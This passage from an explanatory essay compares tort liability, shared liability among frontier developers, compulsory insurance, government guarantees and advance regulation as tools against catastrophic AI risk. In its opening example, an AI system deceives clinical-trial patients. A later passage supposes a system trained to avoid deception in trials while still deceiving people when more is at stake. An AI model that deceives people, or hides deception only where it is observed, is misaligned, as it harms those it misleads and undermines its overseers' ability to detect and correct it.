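If the system mixes up records, the damages are zero. The developer has a 10% chance of owing $80 billion, so its expected payment is $8 billion, which equals the expected harm from extinction.

This works only if C is the harm that the developer could expect in advance, which is how Weil defines it. But he also writes that estimating C means finding out how much harm the system has done. Measured that way, if only the deception happened, C would be $50 million and E would be 1, and the award would fall to $8 billion. With a 10% chance of owing that, the developer would expect to pay only $800 million. A court can set the right incentive only if it also knows how likely the accident was.

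Weil suggests estimating N by having researchers test a model for each route to disaster they can think of. For each route, they would estimate the probability that the model is capable of following it and the probability that it would do so if it could. The total would be a lower bound, since nobody can list every route.

An award of $80 billion would also be far more than the patients lost. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses sending part of such awards to an AI safety fund.

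### Juries, the Constitution and missing warnings

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could estimate these risks well. Their estimates would vary widely and leave out much of the available information, so developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. Weil was more optimistic in a 2024 podcast interview (AXRP, episode 28). He pointed out that juries already put a number on pain and suffering after hearing from experts. He argued that juries don't need to be accurate in every case as long as they aren't biased in one direction.

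That argument is weaker for the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $400 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $100 billion or $700 billion. The average award is right, but a developer that can pay at most $500 billion would pay only $300 billion on average.

The economist Robin Hanson instead proposed a fixed formula that would raise damages according to how many items an accident matched on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. This would leave juries less discretion, but Weil considers the formula arbitrary. He prefers a rough estimate of the actual risk to a precise score that may have little to do with that risk.

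American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be compared with the victim's own loss. In the clinical trial example, the punitive award would be 1,600 times the victims' loss. Weil told AXRP that courts are unlikely to make the changes he wants. They never adopted Polinsky and Shavell's simpler proposal to use punitive damages to make up for injurers who escape liability. A state legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. Weil thinks a statute might also satisfy the Supreme Court's concern that companies have fair notice of what they could owe, but fair notice wouldn't make an award that large proportionate.

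A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making the disaster less likely. It could train a system not to deceive patients in trials without stopping it from deceiving people when more is at stake. In theory the formula removes the benefit of doing this. If the chance of deception in trials falls from 10% to 1% and the risk of extinction stays the same, the award rises to $800 billion, and the developer still expects to pay $8 billion. But a developer that can pay at most $500 billion would expect to pay only $5 billion, and it would pay nothing if it prevented deception in trials completely.

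Weil told AXRP that he worries about this possibility. The formula partly addresses it by assigning most of the damages to injuries whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. That helps only if courts can distinguish a precaution that makes a system safer from one that hides the problem.

The proposal also works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every disaster, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten near misses per disaster, punitive damages probably couldn't deter the most extreme risks. At the value given above for extinction, a developer with $500 billion would bear the full expected cost only if near misses were 16,000 times as common as extinction. The near misses wouldn't have to happen, because the expectation of having to pay makes a developer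 careful. But nobody knows how often the most dangerous systems would cause a near miss before a disaster.

### Making developers pay for one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier developer causes a disaster and can't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. US states use a similar arrangement for insurers, whose guaranty funds pay claims when one of them becomes insolvent. The proposal goes further than joint and several liability because the other developers would owe money even if they had nothing to do with the disaster.

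Suppose six developers can each pay $200 billion, and one of them has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion accident. If the accident happens, that developer pays $200 billion and the other five pay $160 billion each. Victims recover all of their losses instead of a fifth. Each of the five expects to pay $160 million a year for a danger it did not create, so it has a reason to want the sixth to be more careful.

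Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices, paying for outside audits and sharing tools that make AI systems easier to control. They might also set up a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators and many of the largest US law firms have done. The mutual could offer more cover to developers that meet higher safety standards.

However, each developer would prefer the others to do the monitoring. Inspections that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk in the example would save the five developers $400 million in total but only $80 million each. None would pay for the inspections alone, although all would gain by splitting the cost. Six companies can probably reach such an agreement more easily than sixty. Still, nuclear operators shared liability for several years before Three Mile Island without policing one another effectively.

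Developers also need a way to stop a careless rival. Trout points out that even if every developer meant well, the one that most underestimated the danger might release a system that all the others would have held back. The more developers there are, the more likely this becomes. The threat of a $160 billion bill gives the other developers a reason to object, but they have no right to inspect the model before release or to block it.

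The careless developer's incentive would improve only if its rivals put pressure on it, because it would still pay no more than $200 billion. That incentive would weaken if the rivals started paying sooner. Friedman considers this option because bankruptcy could destroy a company that was close to a major safety breakthrough, or let less scrupulous owners buy its technology. If the rivals took over after the first $50 billion, the careless developer would lose three quarters of its financial reason to prevent the accident unless it had to pay them back, so Friedman suggests treating their payments as loans.

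The proposal could also penalize careful developers. Friedman would give riskier companies a larger share of the bill, using a formula that might include computing power, the size of a company's models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure a company's size, so a large developer with excellent safety practices could owe more than a small reckless one, and could reduce its share only by becoming smaller. Some careful companies might stop building frontier models to avoid the liability, which would leave frontier development to companies less worried about liability.

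Cooperation on safety can also make collusion easier. Friedman suggests an exemption from antitrust law so that developers can make safety agreements without fear of prosecution. But companies that can legally discuss tests and release dates could use the same meetings to delay a competitor's product. They would also have a reason to protect each other in court, because in the example, proof that one developer's model caused the accident would cost each of the others $160 billion.

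Even if they cooperated perfectly, six equally rich developers could pay at most six times as much as one. In the example, that is $1.2 trillion, or 12% of the cost of a $10 trillion accident. They might be able to pay less, since a disaster that turned the public against AI would reduce the value of all six.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would add little to what the richest developers can pay, so the case for requiring it depends on whether insurers make developers safer. Trout describes when insurers reduce risk and when they only price it.

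People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million. With smaller policies, an insurer can start with a guess and adjust its prices as claims come in. But it can't wait for claims to learn about an accident that could bankrupt it, so it has to study the danger in advance.

Trout also expects more from a specialized insurer, preferably a mutual, than from several competing general insurers. If an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a competitor can offer that customer a lower premium and take the business. A mutual that covers the whole industry doesn't have this problem, and its customers benefit directly from having fewer accidents.

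The law also has to be clear and fairly strict, because an insurer can save money by helping its customers avoid blame. Trout cites research by Schwarcz and Wolff which found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information. Under negligence, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with what its industry usually does, so an insurer that covers the whole industry would bring the worst developers up to the usual standard but might resist raising that standard.

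Finally, insurers have to know that a danger exists. Trout finds that they have priced recognized but uncertain risks, such as nuclear accidents, fairly well. The terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 caught them unprepared, though governments and financial markets did not foresee the attacks either.

Trout uses these conditions to compare two possible laws. One would require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers would probably compete on price and exclude disasters, and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. The other would require only the few frontier companies to buy cover, with limits of $2 billion or more for specific catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or biological weapons, and developers could not use their own subsidiaries as insurers.

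Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars. Trout expects they would not offer much more than $500 million. For larger policies, the government would have to encourage developers to form a mutual, or threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford.

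Even a premium that perfectly reflected the insurer's risk would give a developer only a weak incentive to prevent the largest accidents. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution that halves that chance prevents $500 million of expected harm a year, but it reduces expected claims on a $2 billion policy by only $10 million, so the insurer has little reason to insist on it. Trout expects most of the benefit of insurance to come from other sources, including shared safety research and a cautious outsider's check on overconfident founders.

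Weil would tie the amount of insurance a developer must buy to what its system can do. He told AXRP that a regulator would estimate the worst harm the system could cause, and the developer could release it only after buying that much cover. The insurer would have much more at stake, but insurers can't cover the largest accidents. Weil puts the largest available policies at around $10 billion, and Trout doubts that any company has more than $20 billion of cover in total. Requiring a developer to insure $1 trillion of harm would effectively ban the system's release. Weil was still presenting a requirement of this kind in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026).

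Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about insuring smaller losses. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, they argue that businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers shared data and agreed on standards. They warn that past claims will be a poor guide to future ones, since the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. Insurers would instead set premiums by testing each system and monitoring how the customer uses it. The paper's contributors include employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

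Insurers have done this kind of technical work before. In 1894 they helped found Underwriters Laboratories to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. Its mark of approval became a condition for getting insurance, and governments later wrote its standards into law.

But the same research shows why frontier developers are harder to insure. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a single flaw could lead to thousands of claims. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at these companies for now. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses six tests of insurability, including whether the possible loss is limited and whether insurer and customer can agree on a premium. A $10 trillion accident fails the limited-loss test at any premium.

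### A government guarantee above private insurance

Trout and colleagues propose a government guarantee for losses larger than private insurers can bear. Private insurers would cover the first layer, perhaps up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and the government would cover most of the rest. After September 11, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and major construction projects stalled until the government stepped in. A guarantee agreed in advance could prevent something similar after an AI disaster. In return, the government could demand better security, more disclosure and a fee.

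The effect on safety depends on where the guarantee starts and how the government charges for it. Suppose a developer can pay $200 billion and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion accident. A precaution would halve that chance, preventing $500 million of expected harm a year. The table assumes that the developer either bears the cost of harm below the guarantee or pays a premium that accurately reflects its risk.

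| Arrangement | Developer's expected cost per year without the precaution | Saved by taking the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | $200m | $100m |
| Free guarantee that starts after the developer has paid $200bn | $200m | $100m |
| Free guarantee above $20bn | $20m | $10m |
| Guarantee above $20bn for a fixed fee of $980m | $1bn | $10m |
| Guarantee above $20bn for a fee equal to its expected cost | $1bn | $500m |

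A free guarantee does not weaken the developer's incentive if it only pays victims after the developer has run out of money. If it instead starts paying at $20 billion, it removes 90% of the developer's reason to take the precaution. Charging a fixed fee for the guarantee makes the developer bear the full expected harm when it decides whether to release a system, but gives it no extra reason to be careful. Only a fee that falls when the risk falls affects both the release decision and the level of care. If such a fee covered a tenth of the guarantee's expected cost, the precaution would save the developer $59 million, less than it would save with no guarantee.

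Existing government guarantees are poor examples to follow. Trout and colleagues describe the US terrorism insurance program as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made companies less careful. Trout notes that the government set the fees for its guarantee to nuclear operators by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower its fee by designing a smaller plant but not by running the plant more safely.

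On the other hand, developers may already expect the government to rescue them, which amounts to a free guarantee. If so, charging them for an explicit guarantee would make them more careful than they are now.

Trout's own proposal is a compulsory government program in which developers pay a fee for each large training run. A regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk. To encourage honesty, respondents would earn more for answers that were more common than the group had predicted. For example, they would earn a bonus for an answer that 30% of respondents gave if the group had expected only 15% to give it. Developers would still want to understate their own risks, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. The developer would still have a reason to exaggerate its rivals' risks, so most respondents would have to be independent.

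Because developers would pay the fee in advance, in effect as a tax on risk, it could make them bear the expected cost even of human extinction. However, a survey measures only what experts believe, and they disagree widely. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5%, while a tenth of respondents said 25% or more. A fee based on 25% would be five times as large as one based on 5%.

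Weil told AXRP that he generally likes such taxes but thinks they are poorly suited to AI. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Courts can learn more about a system after it causes an accident. A fee based only on computing power would repeat the mistake of the nuclear fees, so the survey would need separate questions about each developer's systems and precautions.

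### Liability compared with rules set in advance

Governments can also require safety measures before anyone is hurt. In a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell compared liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

The best argument for liability is that it lets developers use what they learn about safety to choose their own precautions, such as waiting six months for better safety tools. Weil told AXRP that nobody yet knows which steps would make an advanced AI system safe, and that developers are more likely than Congress to find out. Rules can also become outdated quickly. Friedman gives the example of a rule requiring audits only for models above a certain size, which would miss a new design that was dangerous at a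 smaller size.

But a developer that knows more than a regulator may still judge the risk badly. Trout suggests that the company that builds the most powerful agents fastest probably also underestimates the danger most. Governments also know some things that developers don't, such as the results of classified weapons research. Developers therefore seem better placed to work out how to make a system safer, but it's less clear that they alone should decide whether it is safe enough to release.

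Developers' limited ability to pay damages is a reason for using rules to prevent the largest accidents. In the earlier example, a developer that could pay $500 billion bore only 14% of the expected harm from its systems. A regulator with the power to block a release can use it regardless of the developer's assets. The largest developers can pay in full for most smaller accidents, so this argument for rules doesn't apply to those accidents.

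Whether anyone would sue also depends on the kind of harm. Weil points out that an AI accident usually involves a particular system and particular victims, which makes it much easier to bring to court than climate change. But nobody could sue after extinction, and investigators may not be able to trace an engineered virus to the model that helped design it. Some dangerous conduct is too indirect for a lawsuit. The Institute for Law & AI describes a company whose actions lead its competitors to move faster and take less care. Courts would not hold that company responsible for accidents its competitors then caused, though a rule that applied to every company could slow them all down.

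Liability often costs less to run than regulation, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while regulators have to supervise safe and dangerous companies alike. This is a strong argument for using liability to govern the many thousands of businesses that use AI, but it matters much less for the handful of companies that train frontier models. In the earlier example, one developer's systems caused $1.11 billion of expected harm a year, not counting extinction. Inspections that cost $50 million a year would be worthwhile if they reduced that harm by 5%. Lawsuits over near misses would also be expensive, with billions of dollars at stake and experts on both sides.

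Shavell's four points therefore favor liability for accidents that a developer can pay for and victims can prove, and regulation for disasters that could bankrupt the developer or leave nobody to sue. Scholars still disagree about which to rely on more. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues against the view of van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Trout's paper on the nuclear precedent, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, favors clear liability and compulsory insurance but does not claim that they can fully replace regulation.

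Using both regulation and liability requires some care, because courts sometimes decide that a regulation displaces the right to sue. Weil told AXRP that any new safety law should say explicitly that it doesn't. If a court decided that it did, a developer that followed the rules would have no financial reason to do more, even if it knew they were inadequate.

Weil also accepts that liability may fail if dangerous systems rarely cause smaller accidents first. In that case, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release, as the FDA does for new drugs. Approval would work even if the developer had no money and no smaller accidents came first. The regulator could also require the developer to produce the evidence of safety, instead of working out for itself how to make the system safe. But it would still have to judge that evidence, and Weil doubts that anyone can yet write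 rules that would ensure the most advanced systems are safe.
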